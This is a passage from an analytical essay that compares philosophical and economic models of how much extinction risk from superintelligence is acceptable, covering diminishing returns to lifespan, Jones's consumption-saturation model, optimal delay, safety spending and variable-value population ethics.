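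If the ties fade at a constant rate, adding up future years weighted by the strength of the ties gives exactly the saturating curve, and τ sets the rate. Half of a person's remaining ties disappear every 14 years at τ = 20, every 28 years at τ = 40, and every 55 years at τ = 80.

Of the arguments for levelling off, this one fits the curve best, but the result depends on the ties fading completely. If a twentieth of them never faded, the acceptable risk at τ = 40 would rise from 37% to 76%. Nobody has lived long enough for us to know whether any would last. Someone could also hold that an unbroken chain of overlapping ties is enough, however little the two ends have in common, and then there would be no reason to discount.

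How much later years count also depends on whose point of view we take. At 300, the same woman would care about her next 40 years as much as she now cares, at 33, about the 40 ahead of her. A policymaker who counted only people's present interests would ignore this, but one who also counted their later interests would have no reason to treat those later years as worth less. On the impersonal view, a year of life in the distant future counts the same however weak the tie between the person who enjoys it and anyone alive today.

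### Fair innings

In medical ethics, people often defend a limit of about seventy years with the "fair innings" argument, which the philosopher John Harris discussed in *The Value of Life* (1985) and the health economist Alan Williams developed in 1997. According to this argument, everyone should have the chance of a normal lifespan. Someone who dies at 30 has missed out on her fair share, so patients who would otherwise die young should have priority when healthcare is scarce.

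Bostrom points out that the fair-innings argument is usually a claim about fairness between people, whereas the full-cup stance is about how much a year is worth to the person who lives it. In his example, people normally live to 500. A fair innings would then presumably be 500 years, but the cup would still be full at seventy. Someone can accept the fair-innings argument and also think that 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. She would only object to giving one person a 200th year while another could not reach 50.

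So the fair-innings argument can't support a low ceiling on the value of life. It does give a reason to avoid risk, but also a reason to avoid delay. A failed launch would deny a normal lifespan to nearly all of today's children, while a long wait would deny it to people who die young of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. Similarly, some of Stephen Cave's objections to immortality in Cave and Fischer's *Should You Choose to Live Forever* concern overpopulation and social injustice. Those may be good reasons not to extend everyone's life, but they don't make an extra year worth less to the person who gets it.

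### Priority for the worse off

Bostrom thinks that, setting aside the view that a full life is enough, giving priority to the worse off mostly favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have the most reason to want one. He considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, who could wait longer. Life expectancy at birth can be over 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. The gap is smaller when people of all ages are compared by how many years they have left, but people in rich countries still have more.

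Whether old people count as worse off depends on what we measure. Suppose a 10-year-old has 65 years left and an 80-year-old has 8, and the value of further years follows a saturating curve with τ = 40 for both. Considered separately, the child should accept a risk of up to 20% and the 80-year-old up to 82%. If both count equally, the threshold for the pair is 51%.

If having fewer years left makes someone worse off, the 80-year-old gets priority, and giving her double weight raises the threshold to 61%. If having lived fewer years makes someone worse off, the child gets the double weight, and the threshold falls to 40%. Bostrom thinks this second measure is a mistake. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to him that the 10-year-old should have a stronger claim to it just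 for having lived fewer years.

Bostrom prefers to compare total lifespans, which makes their claims equal. For the 80-year-old and the child, the result depends on a forecast of how long each will live. On the figures above, the child can expect a total of 75 years and the 80-year-old 88, so the child has priority. But if life expectancy in rich countries keeps rising as it has recently, Bostrom expects people who are now about 80 to have the shortest total lives, which would give them priority. He says the answer is less clear for poor countries, where many children die in infancy.

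The full-cup stance would change the result even without any priority for the worse off. If the same curve starts at birth instead of today, the acceptable risk for one person stays the same, but the threshold for the pair falls from 51% to 29%. The 80-year-old has already had 86% of the value a life can contain, so her interest in an early launch has little weight compared with the child's interest in waiting.

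In these examples, a curve that makes later years worth less lowers the risk that each person should accept, while extra weight for the worse off only changes whose answer counts most. This difference holds only if the weights depend on how people would fare without superintelligence, as Bostrom's do. A prioritarian could instead give more weight to benefits in the outcomes where a person's life goes badly, which amounts to applying a curve across outcomes. Suppose that every year is equally good for the 33-year-old, but the prioritarian values a life by the square root of its total length. The acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 91%. With a logarithm instead of the square root, it falls to 79%, the same as for a person whose own returns diminish logarithmically. On this version, the children who would die in a failed launch have the strongest claim to priority.

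## Economists who hold that consumption saturates and life does not

Charles Jones applies diminishing returns to yearly consumption, not to length of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; later version published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma*, 2024), he considers a planner who can adopt an AI that makes the economy grow much faster but may kill everyone at the moment of adoption. He concludes that if the AI only makes people richer, the planner should accept a risk of a few percent at most, unless returns to consumption diminish slowly. If it also halves death rates, the planner should accept a risk of more than 25%.

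### What a year of life is worth

In Jones's model, the value of living for one year while consuming an amount c is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1.

Here γ sets how fast returns to consumption diminish, not how fast returns to additional years of life diminish. The constant ū stands for the value of being alive. Jones gives death a value of zero, and when γ is above 1 the second term is negative, so without ū every life would be worse than death.

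To find ū, Jones uses the value that Americans put on avoiding small risks of death. A typical estimate is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or about $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it. If we measure consumption, c, in units of today's average, this ratio makes ū equal 7 when γ = 2, and a year is worth 7 − 1/c.

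An average year today is therefore worth 6. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5, and infinite consumption raises it to 7, so on this curve unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better. With γ = 3 the maximum is 6.5. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, and each doubling of consumption adds 0.69.

### How much risk the planner should accept

The planner adds up the yearly value of everyone alive, now and in the future, with a discount for time. Let ρ be the discount rate, b the birth rate, m the death rate, g the growth rate of consumption and N the current population. For γ above 1, the total comes to

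U(g, m) = N · [ū/(ρ − b + m) − 1/((γ − 1)(ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g))].

The first part is what society would get if everyone were already at the ceiling, and the second is the shortfall, which is smaller when consumption grows faster. The death rate works like a discount rate because fewer of today's people live to enjoy later years. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) credits this idea to a 1985 model by Olivier Blanchard and adds the risk of extinction as a second source of discounting.

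With the subscript 0 for life without AI and 1 for life with it, adopting the AI is worth (1 − x) · U(g1, m1) and never adopting it is worth U(g0, m0). The acceptable risk, which Jones calls a cutoff, is therefore

x = 1 − U(g0, m0)/U(g1, m1).

Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. He sets ρ − b at 1%. With γ = 2, the value per person alive today is then 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, the value goes up to 342, and the acceptable risk is 1 − 325/342, or about 5%. If AI also halves the death rate, the value is 458 and the acceptable risk is 29%. The working paper gives these results:

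| γ for consumption | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If AI doesn't change death rates, the acceptable risk of extinction depends mainly on whether the value of consumption has a ceiling. With logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, a planner should accept about a one in three chance of extinction for 10% growth, and any risk short of certainty for immediate infinite consumption. Jones finds the result for infinite consumption unappealing, and notes that much of the economic literature uses values of γ above 1, which imply a ceiling. With γ = 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7%. The figure would be 14% (one minus 6/7) if consumption without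 AI stayed at today's level, but ordinary growth takes people part of the way to the ceiling anyway.

These figures are for people with average American consumption. Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, because they gain more from getting richer. If the same curve with γ = 2 applies to people who consume a fifth as much, their acceptable risk for 10% growth is 27% instead of 5%. So even if consumption saturates, the case for caution is much weaker for most of the world than for the United States.

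### Why longer lives escape the ceiling

When γ = 2, an extra year of life adds at least 6 to the total, while extra consumption adds at most 1 to a year the person would have lived anyway. Jones (2025) says in lecture slides that people need more years to enjoy the living standards they already have, not a fourth flat-screen television. If AI halved the death rate without speeding up growth, the acceptable risk would still be 26%, so longer lives account for nearly all of the 29%.

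Jones describes lower death rates and extinction risk as "in the same units". People can die of cancer or be killed by AI, and in his model only a person's total risk of dying matters.

The idea predates the debate about AI. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Robert Hall and Jones used it to explain why societies spend a growing share of their income on health as they get richer. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 6 times yearly consumption today, but if consumption doubled, it would be worth 13 times the new amount. People would then have reason to spend a larger share of their income on staying alive. Jones applied the same reasoning to dangerous technologies in *Life and Growth* (2016). He argued that as people get richer, it may be best to slow economic growth, or at least to direct research towards saving lives.

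Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, but discounting at 1% a year lowers the acceptable risk from 50% to about 25%. A life with a 1% annual death rate is worth 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years, and a life with a 0.5% death rate is worth 1/0.015 = 67, only a third more. The acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 50/67, or 25%. The discount also makes the value of a life not quite linear in its length, because it acts like a saturating curve with τ = 100.

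Jones's planner is a utilitarian who includes people not yet born, but the table fits a person-affecting view equally well. Only the difference between ρ and b matters, so a planner who ignored all future births and discounted at 1% would get the same numbers. Jones can therefore be compared directly with Bostrom. If success gave people Bostrom's 1,400 years instead of 200, the acceptable risk in Jones's model with γ = 2 would be 50%. Removing discounting as well would raise it to 93%, close to Bostrom's 97%. So their results differ mainly because Jones assumes a smaller gain in lifespan and discounts it, not because Jones thinks consumption saturates.

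In Jones's model, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable extinction risk if AI only raises consumption, but increases it if AI also halves the death rate. When he lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone falls from 7% to 3% (with γ = 2), because extinction destroys more of what the planner cares about. If the death rate is also halved, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. The combined rate ρ − b + m is then 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so the future with AI counts eleven times as much as the future without it.

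This 91% results partly from how Jones models births. Since births are a fixed share of the population, a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Jones therefore adds an example in which the same number of people are born each year and everyone has the same fixed lifespan. Without discounting, doubling that lifespan doubles total welfare, and the acceptable risk is 50%.

### If the years themselves have diminishing returns

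Jones reaches that 50% by assuming that a life of 200 years is worth twice as much as a life of 100, if consumption per year is the same. In his model, returns to consumption diminish quickly, but returns to years diminish only through discounting. If a life of L years is worth L^0.74, as in Bostrom's middle setting, doubling its length multiplies its value by 1.67, and the acceptable risk falls from 50% to 40%. On a saturating curve that starts at birth, with τ = 50, the acceptable risk is 12%. On the strictest version of the view that a full life is enough, where years after 73 add no value, the acceptable risk is zero.

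Jones gives no argument that the second hundred years would be as good as the first. He follows the convention of adding up yearly utilities. Bommier and Villeneuve write in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life* (2008) that nearly all economic work on the value of life does this, including Hall and Jones's. In such models, an extra year is worth the same no matter how long or good the person's life has already been. These models therefore imply that people are risk-neutral about discounted years of life, which the philosopher John Broome called "surely implausible" in 1993.

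Bommier and Villeneuve instead apply a curve to the whole life. In the simplest version, they add up the yearly utilities u(c) to get a total S and give the life a value of

(1 − exp(−k · S))/k,

where a higher k makes people more averse to risking an early death. If consumption is constant, this is the saturating curve, with τ equal to 1/(k · u(c)). Longer life and higher consumption both bring a person closer to the same ceiling, so Jones's way out is closed. A year may be no less enjoyable than the one before and still add less to the value of the life.

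They tested the two kinds of model against estimates of how much extra pay American workers of different ages require for riskier jobs. With a 3% discount rate, the additive model explained 58% of the variation with age, and the curved model explained 95% with the same number of free parameters. The additive model could match the data only if people had a discount rate of about −8%, meaning they cared more about the distant future than the present.

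The choice of model matters for ordinary health policy. Bommier and Villeneuve compared a programme that saves 2,000 people, most of them old, with one that saves 1,000 people spread evenly over all ages. For a utilitarian with a 3% discount rate, the additive model makes the second programme about 1.1 times as valuable as the first. A more general version of their curved model makes it 3.2 times as valuable, because in that model old people have already had most of the value a life can hold.

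Taken literally, their fit would also overturn Jones's conclusion about longer lives. With discount rates for consumption of 3% to 7%, each further year of life is worth about 8% to 11% less than the one before, so τ is only 9 to 13 years. Even with τ = 13, the 33-year-old with 40 years left would accept a risk of only about 5% in exchange for practically unlimited life. If she instead faced a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, she would accept a risk of about 25%.

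These numbers are unreliable. Other studies of pay and risk found a different pattern with age, and Bommier and Villeneuve say that their estimates depend on the pattern they used. A curve with τ = 13 also implies that 40 more years would give a 20-year-old over 95% of the value that further life could offer her, which is hard to believe. The small risks that workers accept at 30 or 50 are very weak evidence about the value of a 150th year. The paper does establish that additivity is a substantive assumption and that it fits at least one dataset badly.

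Cordoba and Ripoll (2017), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life*, relax the same assumption in another way. In the standard model, raising someone's chance of surviving by one percentage point is worth the same whether that chance is 50% or 98%. Their model separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to the timing of consumption, and the value of the extra percentage point depends on how likely the person already is to survive. They argue that this fits the evidence on the value of life better. Neither pair of economists calculated an acceptable risk of extinction.

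### When the planner can wait

Jones's cutoffs apply to a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. He also has a simpler model in which the planner decides how long to run the AI before switching it off permanently. Each year it runs, consumption grows by 10% and there is a 1% chance of extinction. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the gain from 10% growth then equals the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction. A year of life starts out worth six times yearly consumption, and that multiple rises as people get richer.

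With logarithmic utility it rises slowly, so she should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a total risk of 33%. With γ = 2, she should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, she should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

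Tom Houlden extended this model in a forum post on *The AI Dilemma*. He first allowed for 2% growth while the AI is off, which makes running the AI less attractive. In one case, the best running time fell from 37 years to 15, though in most cases the change was small.

He then considered a six-month pause that would reduce the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with an AI that makes the economy grow by 30% a year. The pause was worthwhile only if returns to consumption diminished slowly and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger reduction. In the best case, it raised the value of the future by about 3%. Faster diminishing returns weaken the case for a pause because a planner with γ = 2 would run the AI for only a few years anyway, so the total risk is already low and making the AI slightly safer adds little benefit.

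Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, and his original table gives zero for most settings. In August 2025 he reported that his code had sometimes missed the optimum and that some of those zeros should be positive, so the table is poor evidence against pausing. The only harm from a pause in his model is that people get rich later, since the model leaves out deaths that AI could have delayed.

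Adding a falling risk to Jones's richer model brings those deaths back into the calculation. Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, with γ = 2 and Jones's other assumptions. If AI would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate, a planner who had to decide now or never should go ahead, since 20% is below the cutoff of 29%. If she can wait, she should do so for about 13 years, until the risk is down to 5%. If AI would bring only the growth, she should wait about 30 years, until the risk is below 1%. When consumption saturates, delay therefore does little harm if AI would bring only growth, but much more if it would also lengthen lives. Even when AI would lengthen lives, a risk can be well below Jones's cutoff and still be too high to accept today. Jones makes a similar point at the end of his paper, noting that his calculations apply once waiting no longer makes the AI safer.

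### If AI also changes the number of people

The blogger harsimony objects in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024) that Jones lets AI change the death rate but not the birth rate. If AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk rises from 30% in Jones's version to 52%. With even faster population growth it could exceed 100%, which is impossible for a probability. Every additional person counts in full, so a planner could justify almost any gamble by the number of people who might be born if it succeeded.

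To prevent this, harsimony applied diminishing returns to population size. Logarithmic returns lowered the acceptable risk to 36%, and a more sharply curved function lowered it to 8%. The 36% isn't reliable, because harsimony set today's population to 1 to simplify the algebra. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the model gives the people now alive no value and greatly understates the loss from extinction. With a population of 8 billion, the logarithm is about 23, faster population growth adds little to it, and the acceptable risk would be much lower. The direction of the effect is still right, because a planner who values each additional person less than the last has less to gain from an AI that would increase the population.

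### Why another model tolerates almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also compare growth with extinction, but they get far lower figures than Jones. Their model covers consumption only, so AI does nothing to lengthen lives. With a 3% discount rate and growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%, their planner accepts a 45% risk if utility is logarithmic, 0.28% if γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% if γ = 2. (In their text the middle figure appears as 0.0028%, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

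They also calculate how long rapid growth would have to last for the planner to accept AI if extinction were certain to follow. The minimum is 42 years with logarithmic utility and 196 years with γ = 1.5. Discounted at 3% a year, anything two centuries away counts for less than 0.3% of what it would count for today, so these long horizons mostly reflect how little the planner gains from growth.

The near-zero tolerance depends on a factor other than γ, which is how far today's consumption is above subsistence. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, at which life is worth no more than death. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. They appear to have used yearly consumption in dollars, with subsistence at one dollar a year. This puts people today so far above subsistence that their wellbeing is practically at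 its ceiling. With γ = 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 times yearly consumption, compared with Jones's estimate of six times.

The next table uses their model, discount rate and growth rates, but sets the value of a year of life at six times yearly consumption.

| γ for consumption | Growiec and Prettner's acceptable risk | With a year of life worth six times consumption |
|---|---|---|
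| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The corrected figures are in line with Jones's. They still support caution, but tolerating an 8% risk is very different from tolerating a risk of a thousandth of one percent. In this kind of model, the constant that represents the value of being alive matters as much as the curvature, though it gets less attention.

Growiec and Prettner give a better reason for caution when they discuss whose attitude to risk should count. They cite evolutionary work by Robson and Samuelson, according to which people should be more averse to a risk that hits everyone at once than to an equal risk that each person faces separately. Jones's planner ignores this difference and treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people see the first as worse, and that taking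 their view would lower his cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner add that a few heads of AI companies may make the real decision, and that their past successes suggest they are unusually willing to gamble.

### Paying to reduce the risk

If consumption saturates, rich societies can give up a good deal of it without losing much, and they could use the money to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much of national income people should spend on reducing the danger. He again starts from the $10 million at which American agencies value a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

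How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. With γ = 2, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% during the Covid-19 pandemic.

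Nobody knows how effective safety spending would be, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. For example, spending nothing would be best if the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. The high average depends on assumptions about effectiveness for which there is little evidence, although the best amount was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations.

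These results count only people now alive, and they depend much less on the value of very long lives than the cutoffs do. The $10 million is an estimate for the years that Americans can already expect, so whether a 150th year would be as good as a 50th doesn't matter here. Diminishing returns matter slightly when Jones adds future people. He includes one future generation as large as the present population and values each member's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead. This raises the best share from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. If the value of a life grew with its length to the power 0.74, a newborn's life would be worth 1.67 times as much instead of twice, and the total at stake would be 2.67 times the value of present lives instead of three times.

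## Future people first, and what saturation does to that case

Jones adds only one future generation to his spending model. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counts everyone who could live if humanity settled other star systems. Stars are already burning through energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives, so every moment of delay loses some of those lives for good.

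To estimate the loss, Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay means the loss of more than ten trillion lives. Computers could support far more people than planets could. He assumes that a star could power 10^42 operations per second and that running a human mind takes about 10^17, so the supercluster could hold 10^38 minds at a time, and the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

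Bostrom concludes that someone who holds the total view should put safety first, even though these numbers seem to make faster technological progress the most urgent of all causes.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom says that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He doesn't spell out the calculation, but it is short. Suppose a settled universe could support people at a steady rate for a billion years. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that period, which is about what lowering the risk by one percentage point would add in expectation. If the risk starts at 20%, the break-even delay is about 12 million years, and it is longer if the galaxies last for several billion years.

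The number of people per star cancels out when trading existential risk against delay, so only the length of the future matters, whether a second's delay loses ten trillion lives or 10^29. By contrast, if only deaths among people now alive count, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 16 months.

The best launch date changes much less than this contrast suggests. In the earlier example, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. With a billion years at stake, humanity should wait until the risk is about one in 100 million, which takes 169 years, compared with 9.4 years when only present people count. If other dangers had a 0.1% chance each year of destroying humanity, and a successful launch would end them, the best wait would be about 38 years.

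Bostrom also considers what follows if only existing people count. If none of them will live to use the resources of space, each of the six billion people then alive would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He compares this with disasters such as poverty and disease, and concludes that preventing extinction would be very important but not overwhelmingly so. But he thinks the chance that some of them will live to use those resources shouldn't be put below about 1%. Those people might live for billions of subjective years, so they would have a strong interest in both safety and speed. Bostrom's 2026 paper quantifies the trade-off between the two.

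In 2003 he already recognized that the size of this personal benefit depends on diminishing returns, and wrote that it was "by no means clear" that the value of longer life must fall sharply. If every year counts equally, a 1% chance of a billion years is worth 250,000 times as much as 40 certain years. That ratio falls to about 3,000 on the power curve with γ = 0.26, and to less than 0.02 on the saturating curve with τ = 50.

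### Why a curve within each life doesn't help

The same curves have no such effect on the case for future people. In a later paper, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a century each. If the 8 billion people now alive gained 1,400 years each, the total gain would be about 1.1 × 10^13 years, so the future total is roughly 90,000 times larger.

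| Curve within each life | Value of future lives divided by value of 1,400 years for everyone now alive |
|---|---|
| Linear | 89,000 |
| Power, γ = 0.26 | 177,000 |
| Saturating, τ = 50 | 1,100,000 |

Diminishing returns increase the lead of future people because their lives are shorter. If future people also lived for 1,400 years each, the ratio would be 89,000 on every curve, because each curve would rescale every life by the same factor.

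The exception is a future with few people and very long lives. If the 10^18 years belonged to 8 billion people who lived for 125 million years each, a saturating curve would make their lives worth no more in total than the 1,400-year lives of people alive today. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue more generally in *No Easy Eutopia* that if well-being grows ever more slowly with length of life, a small population of very long-lived beings would miss most of the value that a larger one could have. Whether new people should therefore replace those who have already lived long is a separate question.

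### Will the future be that long?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument and questions the numbers. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a model by Toby Ord in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth only four times as much as a century of human life if the risk is 20% per century, but nearly a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

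Suppose that people can reduce the risk this century but not in later ones. If they eliminate it entirely, they gain exactly v. Halving the risk gains half of v, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because a higher risk gives them more to remove but a shorter future to save. When the risk is 20%, cutting it by one percentage point is worth 5% of a century, or five years, compared with Bostrom's 10 million.

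Thorstad tests several ways to rescue the larger figure. If the Nth century is worth N times as much as the present one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only half a century. If value grows with the square of N, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century at once would add only five-ninths of a century in the constant-value model.

Thorstad considers the "time of perils" hypothesis the most promising defense of the argument. It holds that humanity faces high risk for a few centuries and then becomes very safe. But he argues that the evidence for it is weak, and it would have to be true in an extreme form. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a 10-million-year delay only if the later risk fell to about one in ten million per century.

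Still, Thorstad's result is fragile if we're unsure how high the risk will be. A 1% chance that it falls to one in ten million would by itself make a percentage point worth 100,000 years. Bostrom also argues that superintelligence might protect people from other dangers, which makes the time-of-perils hypothesis more plausible. Those who reject the hypothesis therefore need either to be very confident that it's false or to have a reason to ignore small chances of enormous futures.

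In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) makes a related objection to the figure of 10^16 future lives. Bostrom multiplied it by a reduction in risk of one-millionth of a percentage point and got an expected gain of 100 million lives. But to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving for a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century, roughly 100,000 times lower than a risk of 20%. People alive today have little control over most of those centuries.

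Thorstad also shows how much other dangers raise the cost of saving a year of life by reducing biological risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1% would save a year of life for between $0.13 and $5 in their most favourable model. If humanity faces enough other dangers to bring the total risk to 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the spending lowers the risk in this century only, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Thorstad adds that a steady population of a billion is not a cautious assumption, because standard demographic models give a significant chance that it will fall well below that.

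Future people still matter after these corrections. Four more centuries with 8 billion people alive would contain 3.2 trillion years of life, ten times what people now alive can expect without new technology. A continuing risk of 20% per century would also reduce the remaining life expectancy of people who hoped to live for 1,400 years, leaving them with about 340 years.

### When each new life adds less

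Value might also level off as the number of people who ever live grows. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, notes that many people think an increase in population is worth more when the population is small. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, explains Hurka's analogy with endangered species. People work hard to save the last few members of a species because so few are left, and perhaps the same is true of human beings.

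Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-additive axiologies in large worlds*, write the simplest version of this view as

V = (average well-being) × g(n),

where n is the number of people who ever live and g rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. Philosophers call this a variable-value view. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng discussed the same formula under the name Theory X′.

A variable-value view is a compromise between the total view and the average view. On the total view, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and many philosophers want to avoid it. On the average view, Adam and Eve, with a well-being of 100 each, would do wrong to create a hundred people with a well-being of 99 each. A variable-value view behaves like the total view when there are few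 people and like the average view when there are many.

For a worked example, keep average well-being at today's level and let the value of n lives be

K(1 − exp(−n/K)), with K = 100 billion lives.

The first life has a value of one, and the total value of all lives can never exceed 100 billion. About 117 billion people have been born so far, and their lives are together worth 69 billion. Future lives can therefore add at most 31 billion, however long humanity lasts. A future with a trillion people is worth almost as much as one with 10^16.

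The result depends heavily on K. If K is a trillion, the rest of the future is worth about 890 billion lives. If K is 10 billion, it is worth about 83,000, so losing all future people would count for no more than the destruction of a small city. The curve therefore has to bend late enough that the future still matters, but early enough that its value isn't astronomical.

### What the ceiling does to risk and delay

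Now return to the choice between launching a dangerous technology today and never launching it. Suppose that humanity would survive for a very long time without it, so that a failed launch destroys the same future whichever curve applies. Present people gain 1,400 years instead of 40 if the launch succeeds. The acceptable risk is then:

| Value of years within a life | Present people only | Future worth 31 billion lives | Future worth 10^16 lives |
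|---|---|---|---|
| Every year equal | 97% | 81% | 0.001% |
| Saturating, τ = 50 | 45% | 11% | 0.00004% |

If every year of life counts equally, a ceiling on the value of future lives moves the answer most of the way back to the one the person-affecting view gives. With the same ceiling but steeply diminishing returns within each life, future people keep much more influence on the answer, because present people gain less from living for centuries.

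The best delay follows the same pattern. Under the ceiling, a delay takes almost nothing from future people, because there will be more than enough of them anyway. They lose only if humanity dies out. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, adding a future worth 31 billion lives lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11 years if every year counts equally, and from 11 to 33 years if τ = 50.

However, the table treats the gains of people now alive separately from the curve for new lives, whereas Hurka's formula multiplies the curve by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. If 10^16 people are still to come, even 1,400 years for everyone now alive barely changes the average, and the acceptable risk falls from 81% to a few thousandths of 1%.

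The same problem arises if the ceiling applies to total well-being instead of the number of people. Humanity would eventually come close to the ceiling even without the technology, so long lives for present people would add almost nothing to the total, and the acceptable risk would be practically zero. The ceiling favours present people only if it limits what new people add but not what present people can gain. Treating the two groups differently needs a separate argument, such as the person-affecting idea that existing people have a special claim.

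### How high must the ceiling be?

Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, use the same curve and ask how large K would have to be. They suppose that 120 billion people have lived in the past, which matches demographers' estimates, and that a trillion much happier people will live in the future. Surely adding one more happy professor in 2023, without affecting anyone else, would not make the world worse. But she would lower the average, so on Hurka's formula she makes the world worse unless K is at least 2.3 trillion.

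With K that high, the calibrated variable-value view is close to the total view in cases like Parfit's. Compare 10 billion people who have excellent lives with a larger population whose lives are each 1% as good. The larger population is better once it exceeds 1 trillion people on the total view, or 1.3 trillion on the calibrated view, so calibrating the view this way does little to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

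A ceiling of 2.3 trillion would still make the future thousands of times less valuable than 10^16 lives. But the required K grows with the imagined population. If the professor's life should also not make a future of 10^16 people worse, K has to be about 2.3 × 10^16, and the curve then removes only about a fifth of the future's value. A supporter of the view could avoid this by limiting how much one person's well-being can add to the value of the world. Spears and Stefánsson acknowledge this reply but point out that large benefits to people who are already very well off would then count for almost nothing.

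### Ancient Egyptians and distant aliens

James Hudson raised a different objection in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* (1987). In Sider's retelling, someone can create a hermit who would have a good life and never affect anybody else. On the average view, whether this is right depends on how the ancient Egyptians lived. Creating her is wrong if there were many of them and they lived much better than she would, because she lowers the average, but it is right if their lives were miserable. This seems absurd, and it is a problem for Hurka's formula too.

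Sider shows that not every compromise has this problem. He ranks people with good lives from the happiest down and gives each slightly less weight than the one before. Adding a good life then always makes the world better, yet total value has a ceiling. But the view gives the most weight to the people who are best off, and Sider doesn't endorse it. It also fails when someone creates two hermits, because the Egyptians affect how much each hermit's well-being counts relative to the other's.

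The worked example has a similar problem. If historians discovered that another 50 billion people had lived in the past, the value of the future would fall from 31 billion lives to 19 billion. People now alive should then accept a greater risk of extinction, even though nothing about the future would have changed.

The size of the unaffected population could also undo saturation. Tarsney and Thomas prove that when this background population is large enough, a variable-value view ranks outcomes like a critical-level view, on which a new life improves the world if it is better than some fixed level, here the average well-being of the background population. In a huge population, the weight the view gives to population size has almost stopped rising, and a new person matters mainly through her small effect on the average. Each additional life above that average then adds about the same amount,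 so the astronomical number of possible future people matters again.

The background could include past animals and beings on other planets as well as past humans. Tarsney and Thomas argue that it is much larger than the present human population, but they don't claim to have shown that it is large enough in every case. The result also depends on how good the background lives are. If most of the background is animals with poor lives, almost any human future is an improvement, but if most of it is very happy aliens, a future of ordinary human lives could make the universe worse.

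### Is total value linear or bounded?

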